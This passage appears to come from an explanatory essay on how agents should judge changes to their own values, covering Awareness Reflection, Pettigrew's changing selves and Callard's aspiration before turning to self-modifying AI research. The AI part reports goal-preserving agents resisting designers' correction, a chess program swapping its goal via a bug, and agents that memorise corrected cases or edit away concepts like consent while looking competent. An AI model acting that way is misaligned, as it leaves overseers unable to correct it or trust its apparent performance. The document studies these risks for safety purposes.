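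## Whose values should judge the change

An agent that cannot justify a value for its catch-all may still expect to understand some of what the catch-all contains later. Steele and Stefánsson advise it to ask how it would judge those outcomes if it understood them. Their principle of Awareness Reflection requires an agent's present attitudes to match those it expects to have once it is more aware, provided nothing else about it changes. They adapted it from a principle about ordinary learning that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Redesigning the agent's goals will usually change something else as well, and the agent then has to decide whether its later self would be a better judge or only a different one.

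### Agreeing in advance with a more aware self

For beliefs, the principle is

P(A | P₊) = P₊(A)

P gives the agent's present probabilities, and P₊ gives those it might have after becoming more aware. On the left-hand side, P₊ stands for the proposition that the agent will have those probabilities and will be no less rational or informed than it is now. If the agent supposes that it will give A a probability of 0.6 once it is more aware, it should give A a probability of 0.6 on that supposition. Otherwise it would disagree with someone exactly like itself except for having thought of more possibilities.

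An agent will rarely know which probabilities it will end up with. Suppose it considers several candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, which between them cover every possibility. By the laws of probability,

P(A) = Σ P(Pᵢ) · P(A | Pᵢ)

Awareness Reflection lets the agent replace P(A | Pᵢ) with Pᵢ(A), so

P(A) = Σ P(Pᵢ) · Pᵢ(A)

The agent's present probability for A is therefore the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each is.

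In their 2022 paper, Steele and Stefánsson apply the same idea to the value of an outcome o, which may be an outcome of the catch-all. If v is the agent's present value function and v₊ a more aware one, then

v(o | v₊) = v₊(o)

To turn this into an expected value, they start from a formula of Richard Jeffrey's, which treats the value of an outcome as the average value of its more specific versions:

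v(o) = Σ P(vᵢ | o) · v(o and vᵢ)

They assume that the agent does not care which values it will have, since all the candidates would come from understanding more. In that case v(o and vᵢ) equals v(o | vᵢ), which by Awareness Reflection equals vᵢ(o). If the outcome is also no evidence about which values the agent will have, P(vᵢ | o) is just P(vᵢ), and

v(o) = Σ P(vᵢ) · vᵢ(o)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that it would value the unknown effects of a redesign at −5 if it understood them, and a 0.3 probability that it would value them at −40. It should value them now at 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−40) = −15.5.

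This form assumes that greater awareness will not change the probabilities of the events in the table, including the catch-all. If it might, the agent has to multiply each possible probability by the value that goes with it, then average the products. Suppose the agent is equally likely to end up giving the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10, or a probability of 0.3 and a value of −50. The catch-all's expected contribution is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−15) = −8. Averaging the probabilities and the values separately would give 0.2 × (−30) = −6. The second figure understates the danger because the catch-all is more probable in the case where it is worse.

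The value functions must also share a scale, so Isaacs's objection to averaging utilities applies here too if the agent expects its values to change radically.

### The betting argument

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the principle with someone deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home watching television. This person has thought only of sun and cloud, gives each a probability of 0.4, and keeps 0.2 for some kind of weather they have not thought of. (It is mist.)

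Suppose this person thinks there is an even chance that they will still give sunshine a probability of 0.4 once they think of the missing weather. Conditional on this happening, they now give sunshine a probability of 0.6, which breaks Awareness Reflection. A bookmaker can offer them three bets.

- Bet 1 costs 0.3 and pays 1 if the person comes to hold the 0.4 opinion and the day is sunny.
- Bet 2 costs 0.3 and pays 0.6 if the person does not come to hold that opinion.
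- Bet 3 costs 0.1 and pays 0.2 if the person does come to hold it.

Each price is fair by the person's present beliefs. If the person later comes to think the probability of a sunny day is 0.4, the bookmaker pays them 0.4 for a fourth bet, in which the person promises to pay 1 if the day is sunny. That price is fair by their new beliefs. The table shows the person's net gain or loss on each bet, counting its price.

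| | Other opinion | 0.4 opinion, sunny | 0.4 opinion, not sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Bet 2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Bet 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Bet 4 | no bet | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The person loses 0.1 whatever happens. If they had erred in the other direction, the bookmaker could have reversed the bets.

Steele and Stefánsson respond to the objection that people cannot predict their reaction to a discovery they cannot describe. They argue that people need only predict how the discovery might change their confidence in familiar things, such as sunshine. If people cannot do even that, P(A | P₊) is undefined and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. The principle then gives them no guidance, because it requires the two sides to be equal only when both exist.

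More seriously, the bets work whatever causes the change of opinion. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who has just swallowed psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and knows that in ten minutes they will be confident that they are floating in outer space. They should not believe this now, yet a bookmaker who knew about the drug could use the same four bets to take their money. So a sure loss shows that an earlier and a later self disagree, but not which of them is mistaken. The argument supports deferring to the later self only if there is already good reason to think the later self is the better judge.

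Steele and Stefánsson's version for preferences has the same limit. Someone who prefers the beach now, but expects to prefer staying at home once they have thought of mist, should be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home. That seems irrational, since they would be paying to act on less information. But a father who remembers the sleepless nights of raising toddlers might sensibly have a vasectomy so that he can't act on a later desire for another child, because he thinks he understands the matter better now than he will then.

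### Expecting to break reverse Bayesianism

The beach example also shows that Awareness Reflection differs from reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the person expects to end up in one of two equally likely states of opinion.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Other weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Later, first possibility | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later, second possibility | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two later probabilities of sunshine average 0.4, as do those of cloud, so the person satisfies Awareness Reflection. But they now think sun and cloud equally probable and are certain they will later think one three times as probable as the other, so they expect to violate reverse Bayesianism. An agent that anticipates a discovery and plans to follow reverse Bayesianism, however, must satisfy Awareness Reflection. It treats the discovery as a refinement of its catch-all, and reverse Bayesianism requires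 it to keep every old probability unchanged after a refinement, so its expected later probabilities equal its present ones.

The difference often has no effect on behaviour, because someone who considers only their expected later opinions will act as if they expected no change. But it does affect someone who dislikes not knowing what they will come to believe. They may stay home from the beach in case they arrive just as they become convinced that it will be cloudy. An agent with the same dislike might decline a redesign even though its expected opinion of it is favourable.

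### When more than awareness changes

Steele and Stefánsson restrict the principle to cases free of what they call epistemic interferences. A mind-altering drug is one such interference, and an arts festival might be another if it is so overwhelming that it leaves a visitor with a fundamentally different system of beliefs, neither better nor worse than the old one.

A radical redesign will usually fail this condition. Suppose an agent enlarges its memory so that it can follow the consequences of its projects further ahead, and the same edit weakens its attachment to those projects. If it then decides that the projects are not worth pursuing, it may have noticed a flaw it had missed or it may just care less, and we cannot tell which from its new opinion alone.

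A later self can also have different values without being either enlightened or deranged. Pettigrew describes Franklin, who would rather donate part of his pension to health charities than to educational ones, but expects to have the opposite preference by the time he retires. Franklin thinks both preferences are reasonable, and so is the way he will move from one to the other. His later self will be no better informed about what matters, so he has no obvious reason to adopt its preference now.

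With beliefs, an agent can at least ask how reliable its later self will be. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people assess a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine of them agree and are right, while the tenth disagrees and is wrong, and nobody can predict who the tenth will be. Someone who has judged a hypothesis true is therefore 90 per cent confident in it. If they then ask another person at random, who turns out to disagree, their confidence should fall to

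(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

When two people disagree about a fact and know how often people in their position are right, they neither ignore each other nor defer completely. An agent could treat a later self the same way after checking a redesigned copy's predictions against events. It can check the copy's values this way only if there are facts about value. Some philosophers think there are, and that a change in someone's values is a change in their beliefs about those facts. Pettigrew considers that view implausibly strong. Even if it is true, the agent needs a way to tell which self is closer to the facts.

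### Choosing which later selves to trust

To follow Steele and Stefánsson's advice and defer only to more enlightened later selves, an agent needs a modified formula. If E is the proposition that its awareness grows in an enlightening way, it should use

v(o) = Σ P(vᵢ | E) · vᵢ(o)

They think the agent will surely have some confidence in E, however little. A low probability of E does not by itself upset the formula, which depends only on what enlightened selves would think. But the agent must use their judgment to value every outcome, including those in which the redesign corrupts the agent, rather than treat enlightenment as certain. If there is a 90 per cent chance of corruption, the agent should ask what an enlightened self would think of a corrupted life and give that answer a weight of 0.9.

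The agent still has to decide which selves are enlightened. If it counts only selves that share its present values, no change of values can be enlightening. If it accepts each later self's opinion of itself, nearly all of them will count as enlightened. It might instead consult its preferences about its own preferences. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. This wish seems to give him a reason to prefer the self he would become by spending time with her. But Pettigrew points out that Giang could also remove the conflict by dropping the wish, and that there is no principled reason to treat preferences about preferences as decisive.

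The agent can make some progress by separating what a later self has discovered from what that self values. In the memory example, the agent could ask a redesigned copy what consequences of the agent's projects it had found, verify them, and judge them by the agent's original values. If the agent then rejects the projects too, the copy was right by standards both accept. If the agent still wants to pursue them, the remaining disagreement is about values, and neither the copy's better memory nor its record of accurate predictions can settle it. So Steele and Stefánsson's advice works where the agent can isolate the effect of greater awareness, which restores the condition that the redesign broke. But the copy may have made discoveries it cannot convey, if Paul is right that some things can be learned only by experience.

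### Approval that comes with the change

A change to an agent's values can guarantee that the agent will later approve of it. In the example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program replaced its goal with one that is satisfied whatever happens. Milder cases occur in public policy with nudges, which steer people towards a choice while leaving them free to make another. Defenders of nudges judge their legitimacy by asking whether the people affected approve. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew discusses this problem in an article on nudging.

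Guaranteed approval is worthless as evidence. By Bayes' theorem,

P(good | approval) = P(approval | good) · P(good) / P(approval)

where "good" means good by whatever standard the agent wants to apply. If the redesigned agent would approve of the change whether or not it was good, P(approval | good) and P(approval) are both 1, and the probability that the change is good stays where it was. If the agent starts at 0.5, and a redesigned self would approve of 90 per cent of good changes and 60 per cent of bad ones, approval raises the probability only to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. This gives the agent one way to disqualify a judge without relying on the disputed values. It can ask whether that later self would have approved no matter what the redesign had done.

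Later approval can also be uninformative because every option would lead to it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew discusses Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad that she did not have the other. She would be reasoning badly if she became pregnant now on the grounds that she would later be glad of it. She would be equally glad either way, and her present preference for avoiding the risk favours waiting.

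### Present values and later values

Suppose an agent, judging by its present values, rates its life after a redesign at −10 and its life without the redesign at 0. The redesign will also give the agent new values, by which it will rate its new life at 100 however that life turns out.

An agent that judges by its present values refuses, because −10 is less than 0 and the later approval does not enter the calculation. This does not stop the agent from learning. If it discovers that the redesigned life has advantages it had missed, the −10 may rise. But it treats any change in its basic values as a loss unless the change serves the values it already has. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist, which Pettigrew retells, makes this look reasonable. The socialist expects to inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he arranges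 that only his wife can cancel it and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he does ask, many readers think that she should keep her promise. The policy is less attractive for an agent whose present values are themselves poor, since it would protect those just as firmly. (Theorems about artificial agents that protect their goals in this way come in the next section.)

If the agent judges each option by the values it would have after choosing it, it accepts the redesign, since 100 is more than 0. It would accept even if the redesigned life were worth −1,000 by its present standards. This rule favors changes that make the agent easy to satisfy. The same comparison can be sensible when only enjoyment is at stake, as in Pettigrew's example of a choice between two menus. With the first menu, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even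 more, and is then served the sorbet. With the second, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and is then served the ice cream. The diner will prefer ice cream to sorbet in either case, but should obviously choose the sorbet menu and enjoy it. The diner presumably has no commitment to hating sorbet. An agent may be committed to its goals, however, so the comparison may not be sensible for them.

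### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are the person's past, present and future selves. The present self is in charge for now and should decide on behalf of them all. It uses its own probabilities, because every self shares the aim of believing what is true. The selves share no such aim in their values, so it takes a weighted average of those:

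EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · Σᵢ wₛ,ᵢ · uₛ,ᵢ(a, s)

Here uₛ,ᵢ is the utility function that self i has in state s, and wₛ,ᵢ is the weight of that self. The weights are never negative and add up to 1 in each state.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She values self-direction, which police work would not give her. But she has read research by Anat Bardi and colleagues finding that police training makes recruits value conformity more, and she expects to change in the same way. Suppose that her past, present and future selves would all value the conservation job at 6. Her past and present selves value police work at 2, but if she joins, her future self will value it at 18. If the future self has weight w, then

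EU(police) = 2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w

This is more than 6 when w is above 1/4. Aneri therefore joins the police if each weight is one third, but becomes a conservation officer if her future self's weight is 0.2.

Pettigrew sees a danger in weighting all selves equally. The same numbers could apply to someone choosing between making an oppressive society less oppressive and learning to approve of it, and with equal weights, learning to approve would be the better choice. He suggests giving no weight to selves with morally impermissible values, and less weight to other selves the more their values differ from the present self's on matters relevant to the decision. He would give more weight to selves that share the present self's memories and beliefs, and to past selves that made sacrifices for it. He concedes in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of his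 view, that these considerations do not determine exactly how much weight each self deserves.

The self-approving redesign is worth −10(1 − w) + 100w, so the agent accepts it if w, the later self's weight, is above 1/11 (about 0.09). If the redesign installed a satisfaction of 1,000 instead, a weight above 10/1,010 (about 0.01) would be enough. Pettigrew argues, in a similar case, that a self whose values become more extreme also moves further from the current self and so loses weight. This protects the agent only if the weight falls fast enough to stay below 10/(k + 10), where k is the satisfaction the redesign installs. If it falls more slowly, the agent will accept a redesign with a large enough k.

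According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Isaacs's objection also applies, because without a common scale a designer could make the redesign look better just by choosing larger numbers.

Pettigrew shows that his formula can give different answers depending on how finely the agent describes the outcomes, which creates a further problem for agents that lack awareness. In his example, someone is considering adopting a child. If they describe the outcome as "becoming her parent", adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If they also distinguish whether she becomes an introvert or an extrovert, adopting is worth 0, because their later selves would care strongly about this and might prefer the one she is not. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything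 that any past, present or future self cares about. An agent considering a radical redesign cannot do that if its later selves would care about things it has not conceived.

### Working towards values not yet held

In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls a learner's provisional reasons proleptic. The learner knows that these reasons rest on a defective grasp of the value and wants to understand it better. This account does not require the agent to add up the views of different selves. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book in The Philosophical Quarterly, gives the example of Gina, a student wondering whether to take a music appreciation course. She does not much value classical music, but has glimpsed enough in it to be dissatisfied with her own taste.

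Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, poses a dilemma about such people: either their new values continue their old ones, and they have not really changed themselves, or they do not, and it is hard to see how the old self could have created them. She answers that aspirants model themselves on the people they are trying to become, so the later self sets the standard for the earlier self's efforts. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, aspirants cannot settle the conflict between old and new values by deliberating, and instead settle it by working to see the world differently. Callard also rejects the assumption that a person changes by making a single decision from which the rest follows, as a review in The Philosophers' Magazine explains.

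An agent that rewrites its goals in one step is therefore not aspiring, even if it is delighted with the result. Gina could finish the course and still not love the music. Because she could fail in this way, coming to love it would be some evidence that the music is worth loving. A redesign that guarantees the agent's approval cannot fail in this way, so the approval is not evidence of the same kind. Other people can also check Gina's progress. In a passage from her book quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard writes that people who know both the aspirant and the subject can judge whether she should try harder or give up.

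But people can work just as patiently towards bad values. A recruit to a cult may feel dissatisfied with ordinary life, try hard to see the world as the members do, and receive encouragement from experienced members who know the recruit well. The music teacher and the cult member both judge progress by values the newcomer does not yet share. Callard explains how someone can reasonably pursue a value they only half grasp, but the newcomer still needs some other way to tell whether that value is worth acquiring. An agent considering a redesign nobody has tried would not even have a teacher to consult.

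## Artificial agents that rewrite themselves: theorems and tests

Unlike a person, a program can read its own code, so it may be able to prove what a change to itself would do before making it.

### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that doing so now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. It runs two routines side by side. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite meets this condition. Once it finds both, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof search.

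The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the original code, the environment, the utility function and the rules of probability. Some proofs could be short. For example, to show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time the change takes, the machine only has to prove that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility.

Schmidhuber proves that a Gödel machine can take the first improvement it finds without missing a better one. If the machine leaves its code alone, it will keep searching, so the expected utility of doing so already includes any better rewrites it might find later. A new rewrite must have higher expected utility than that. The result holds relative to the machine's axioms, which must be consistent, and to its utility function and original search method. The machine may even replace its utility function,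 but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one.

A Gödel machine adopts a change to itself only if it can prove that the change is an improvement. Some improvements have no proof, because every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Others have proofs too long for the machine to find in time. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt changes because a trial went well. A Gödel machine can do that only if its axioms specify how trial results bear on expected utility.

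The axioms can allow a very wide range of environments, such as any that a computer could simulate. But they must specify in advance what counts as a good result, usually the total of some numerical reward. If a rewrite has a side effect that the axioms do not connect with reward, that side effect will not stop the proof from succeeding. A proof therefore protects the machine against mistakes in reasoning, but not against gaps in its description of what matters.

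### Which agents keep their goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions pursue them too. Everitt and colleagues proved that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it calculates the value of its future. The agent can score future events with the utility function it has now or the one it will have then. It can also either assume that its current policy will choose its later actions or account for the policy it is about to adopt.

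In their chess example, a program found a bug that let it swap its goal for one that is always satisfied. Suppose each move yields a utility between 0 and 1, and each later move counts for nine tenths as much as the one before it, so a perfect future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The program averages 0.6 a move while it tries to win. If it swaps its goal and stops trying, it will get 0.1 a move by the old goal and 1 by the new one. The table gives the value of all the moves after the decision for three kinds of agent.

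| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Present or later | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Later | 6 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent refuses to swap its goal. The hedonistic agent accepts the swap, for the same reason that an agent judging each option by the values it will have later accepts a redesign that makes it easy to please. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it scores the future by its present goal but does not realize that its future self will act differently, so it may adopt a ruinous policy by accident.

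According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will act just as well by the original utility function. In the proof, an agent that is acting optimally considers a new policy that would do worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting the new policy would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent will not do that. Its next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to each later one. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy avoids changing itself. The newer theorem applies to all optimal policies, although they may still make harmless changes to themselves.

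Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since such agents by definition maximize expected utility according to their original goal. The theorem is still useful because its assumptions show what a designer has to supply. The agent must judge the future by its present goal and know what each modification would do. It also needs a probability for every observation on a fixed list and a utility for every possible history, so every outcome must already be in the model. An agent unaware of a side effect is in the same position as the ignorant agent with respect to that effect, even if it is realistic about everything else.

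Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned, it will try to modify itself to stop this kind of learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

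A realistic agent has to compare its present policy with the one it might adopt, which is difficult if the new policy belongs to a more intelligent successor. If the agent could predict everything its successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, according to *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that an agent has to reason about its successor abstractly, and that the usual expected utility framework does not reflect this.

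People already reason this way about machines. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games and could conclude that it was trying to win and reasoning well.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to make this kind of trust precise. They looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would in turn approve building others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

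Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. Since it cannot list the successor's actions, it reasons generally that they will be good because the successor will act only on what it has proved in T. This requires the agent to prove within T that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem says that T, if consistent, can prove "if T proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements T can already prove. The agent therefore cannot give its successor general permission to act on new proofs. It could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, and so on. A Gödel machine meets the same obstacle if the gain from a rewrite depends on trusting proofs that the rewritten version has not yet found.

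The obstacle may be specific to agents that insist on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch positive results for agents that maximize expected utility using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before receiving its evidence.

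An agent may be unable to predict which outcome its successor will bring about, or it may be unaware of some of the possible outcomes. Deep Blue's programmers faced only the first problem. They could have written down every legal move and the three possible results of a game, but they didn't know which would occur. A successor that discovers new kinds of outcome is harder to trust, because the agent's goal may not specify whether those outcomes are good. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models let an agent represent its environment in every detail, as if it stood outside. A real agent is part of its environment and has to use a model small enough to fit inside itself. That model will leave things out, and the agent may later have to replace it.

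### Carrying a goal into a new picture of the world

An agent that replaces its model of the world may find that its goal no longer makes sense. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical program that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the program then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology (its stock of basic things and states) may not include atoms, in which case it cannot tell which states satisfy the goal.

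One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the list of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the designers care about the world and the signal is only a stand-in for it. He proposes translating the goal instead. If U gives a utility to each state in the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to states of the old one, then

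U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o, and φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to o.

To choose φ, the agent also builds a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until each model can substitute for the other as closely as possible. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back with little error. The two models should also predict similar observations.

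De Blanc tested the method on a simulated agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

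The example is easy because the new model is nearly the same as the old one. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only when both models have finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it becomes impractical for large models.

In de Blanc's translation, the probabilities for each new state add up to 1, so the state's translated utility is a weighted average of old utilities and cannot be lower than the worst or higher than the best in the old model. Karni and Vierø's utility for "none of the above" can fall outside that range. An agent that relied on de Blanc's translation would therefore understate the danger of a redesign whose worst effects are worse than anything it has conceived.

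Of these models, only de Blanc's lets an agent begin with an incomplete list of states and extend it. But its method for valuing new states applies only after the agent has found them. An agent deciding before then could translate its goal into a family of possible models, as de Blanc suggests a programmer might do, but somebody would have to specify the family.

### Small errors that grow

Suppose an agent does have a complete model but sometimes chooses badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended the work of Everitt and colleagues to such agents. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice has an expected utility at most ε below the best possible. If it can change itself, its shortfall at step t can be as large as

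min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the chess example. The reason is simple. A loss of δ at step t counts today as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's choice today may cost up to ε, so it may adopt a later policy that loses ε/γᵗ⁻¹ when the time comes. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

If γ is 0.99, a perfect future is worth 100. The table shows how the possible shortfall grows for an agent whose initial error is at most 0.1, and for one whose initial error is at most 0.0001.

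| Step | Largest possible shortfall in the value of the future from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 101 | 0.27 |
| 501 | 15.2 |
| 689 and later | 100 |

The total loss, as the agent calculates it at the start, never exceeds 0.1, so by the agent's own standard nothing has gone wrong. Tětek and colleagues note that the growth matters only to someone who cares about the later steps for their own sake and used discounting for convenience, perhaps because planning further ahead took too much computation. Many designers would be in that position.

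The bound also holds only on average. The same agent could adopt a policy that fails completely after an observation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. The loss would be almost 100 if the observation occurred, but the expected loss would still be just under 0.1.

Errors in what an agent knows behave differently. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, or slightly wrong beliefs, will not adopt a policy that looks worse by its own lights. Its possible loss therefore stays the same over time. That loss need not be small. If each utility is wrong by at most 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the agent can lose up to 2 × 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.2. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to 0.001, the corresponding upper bound is

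2 / (1 − 0.99) − 2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 18

out of a possible 100. An agent that overlooks something with a real probability of 0.2 has a far larger error than 0.001. For an error of that size the formula gives about 190, which is more than the agent has to lose, so it offers no protection at all. Unawareness is not a small mistake in this model, even though it does not grow.

These results describe worst cases, in which an agent can make any change at any time and nobody corrects it. They do not predict that a typical agent will deteriorate this fast. Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing about its own errors would help an agent much, since it would make the same errors when reasoning about them.

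### Edits that damage learning

An agent can also lose the ability to notice its mistakes. An edit that improves its performance now may weaken the conditions that let it learn later. Charles Wang and coworkers called this danger the utility–learning tension in 2025, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply it to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*.

The formal result concerns capacity, roughly the variety of patterns that a learner can represent. A learner with more capacity may need more examples to tell the right pattern from one that fits by coincidence. Suppose a learner chooses among N possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks one that fits every example it has seen. By a standard theorem, it can be 95 per cent confident of an error rate below 5 per cent after ln(N/0.05)/0.05 examples. That is about 200 examples for a thousand rules and about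 475 for a billion. If an agent's edits can increase its capacity without limit, no number of examples fixed beforehand is enough. Wang and colleagues report that such guarantees hold only if a single limit applies to the capacity of every model that the agent's edits could produce.

They infer that an agent could respond to correction by memorizing the cases its overseers corrected and behaving well only in those. An agent could also edit away concepts that seem useless for its current task, such as consent, and then be unable to learn rules that depend on them. Or it could gradually come to give less weight to human correction than to reward from its task. In each case, its visible performance might stay high.

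This differs from the resistance that Everitt and colleagues predicted. A realistic agent refuses correction because correction would interfere with its goal. The agent that Wang and colleagues describe might not object to correction but still fail to benefit from it.

An agent that loses a guarantee that it can learn may still be able to learn. Large neural networks, for example, often generalize well even though they have enough capacity to memorize their training data. Wang and colleagues cite more direct evidence that this ability can be lost: networks trained for long periods on changing data can gradually become unable to learn anything new. Their own evidence is a small synthetic study in which corrections became less effective while visible competence hardly changed. They suggest testing for the problem by giving an agent the same batch of corrections before and after an edit and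 comparing how much the agent changes each time.

An edit that weakens learning would do especially serious damage to an agent facing awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson's advice relies on the agent's later self understanding more, and such an edit makes that less likely.

### Testing an edit instead of proving it

Few useful changes to real software come with a proof that they will raise expected utility. Recent systems measure the effect instead. They are built from language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. Each model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The agent can change its later behavior by editing parts of the harness, while the trained model stays the same.

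In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new rules for itself, but a separate program decides which ones it keeps. When its performance stalls or drops, the agent examines what went wrong and proposes a rule. The program then replays up to three earlier failed sessions and up to two that included successful work, this time applying the new rule. The rule passes if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and lowers no score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. The agent has no tools for changing the test.

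The system was tested with four models on four sets of tasks, which included using apps, working at a command line and serving airline and retail customers. In these 16 runs, the replay test rejected 383 proposed rules. Of those, 211 (55 per cent) fixed the failure that had prompted them but made something else worse. An agent that kept every rule that fixed the immediate failure would have kept all 211.

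The 55 per cent is a share of the rejected rules, not of all the rules the agents proposed. It may also include false alarms, because language models vary from one run to the next and a single drop of 0.05 was enough to reject a rule. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeating a replay would lead to the same decision. But the test will also miss some damage, because it checks at most two sessions of good work.

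Agents with the system completed more of their tasks than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear on their own. The test's main weakness is that it can catch only the harms its scores measure. It caught familiar harms, such as failing a task, in places where the agent had not expected them, rather than outcomes nobody had conceived.

### Whether an edit can be undone

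If a test misses some damage, the agent may want to reverse the edit later. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents can do this, which can be hard. For example, an agent that changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60 cannot restore the old limit unless it recorded the 30 beforehand. If it inserts a new step into a sequence, it may also need a record of the original order.

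Sah and colleagues gave a language model 600 tasks that required changes to a harness. For each task, the model had to write the change, a routine to record what the change would overwrite, and a routine to undo the change. The researchers then tested each undo routine in a range of situations other than the one the model had written it for.

| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The change worked and the model could undo it | 281 |
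| The change worked but the undo routine failed the test | 197 |
| The change did not work | 122 |

Of the 478 useful changes, 197 (41 per cent) lacked a reliable undo routine. Standard methods of asking the model to repair these routines fixed none of them.

The failures had two main causes. First, the original recovery commands covered settings, instructions, tools and routing, but not files, network connections or the order of certain operations. Even a program with access to the correct answers could recover only 48 of the 197 cases with those commands, compared with 191 using a larger set. Given the larger set, the model itself repaired 142 of the 143 cases that needed it. Second, in the 48 cases recoverable with the original commands, the model didn't have enough information about what had gone wrong. Detailed error reports raised its successes in those cases from 0 to 38.

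These results are encouraging for software whose parts the designers can list. The designers had to know what kinds of things a change might affect before they could supply commands to restore them. The test also covered only the parts of the system they had modelled.

### When the effects have spread

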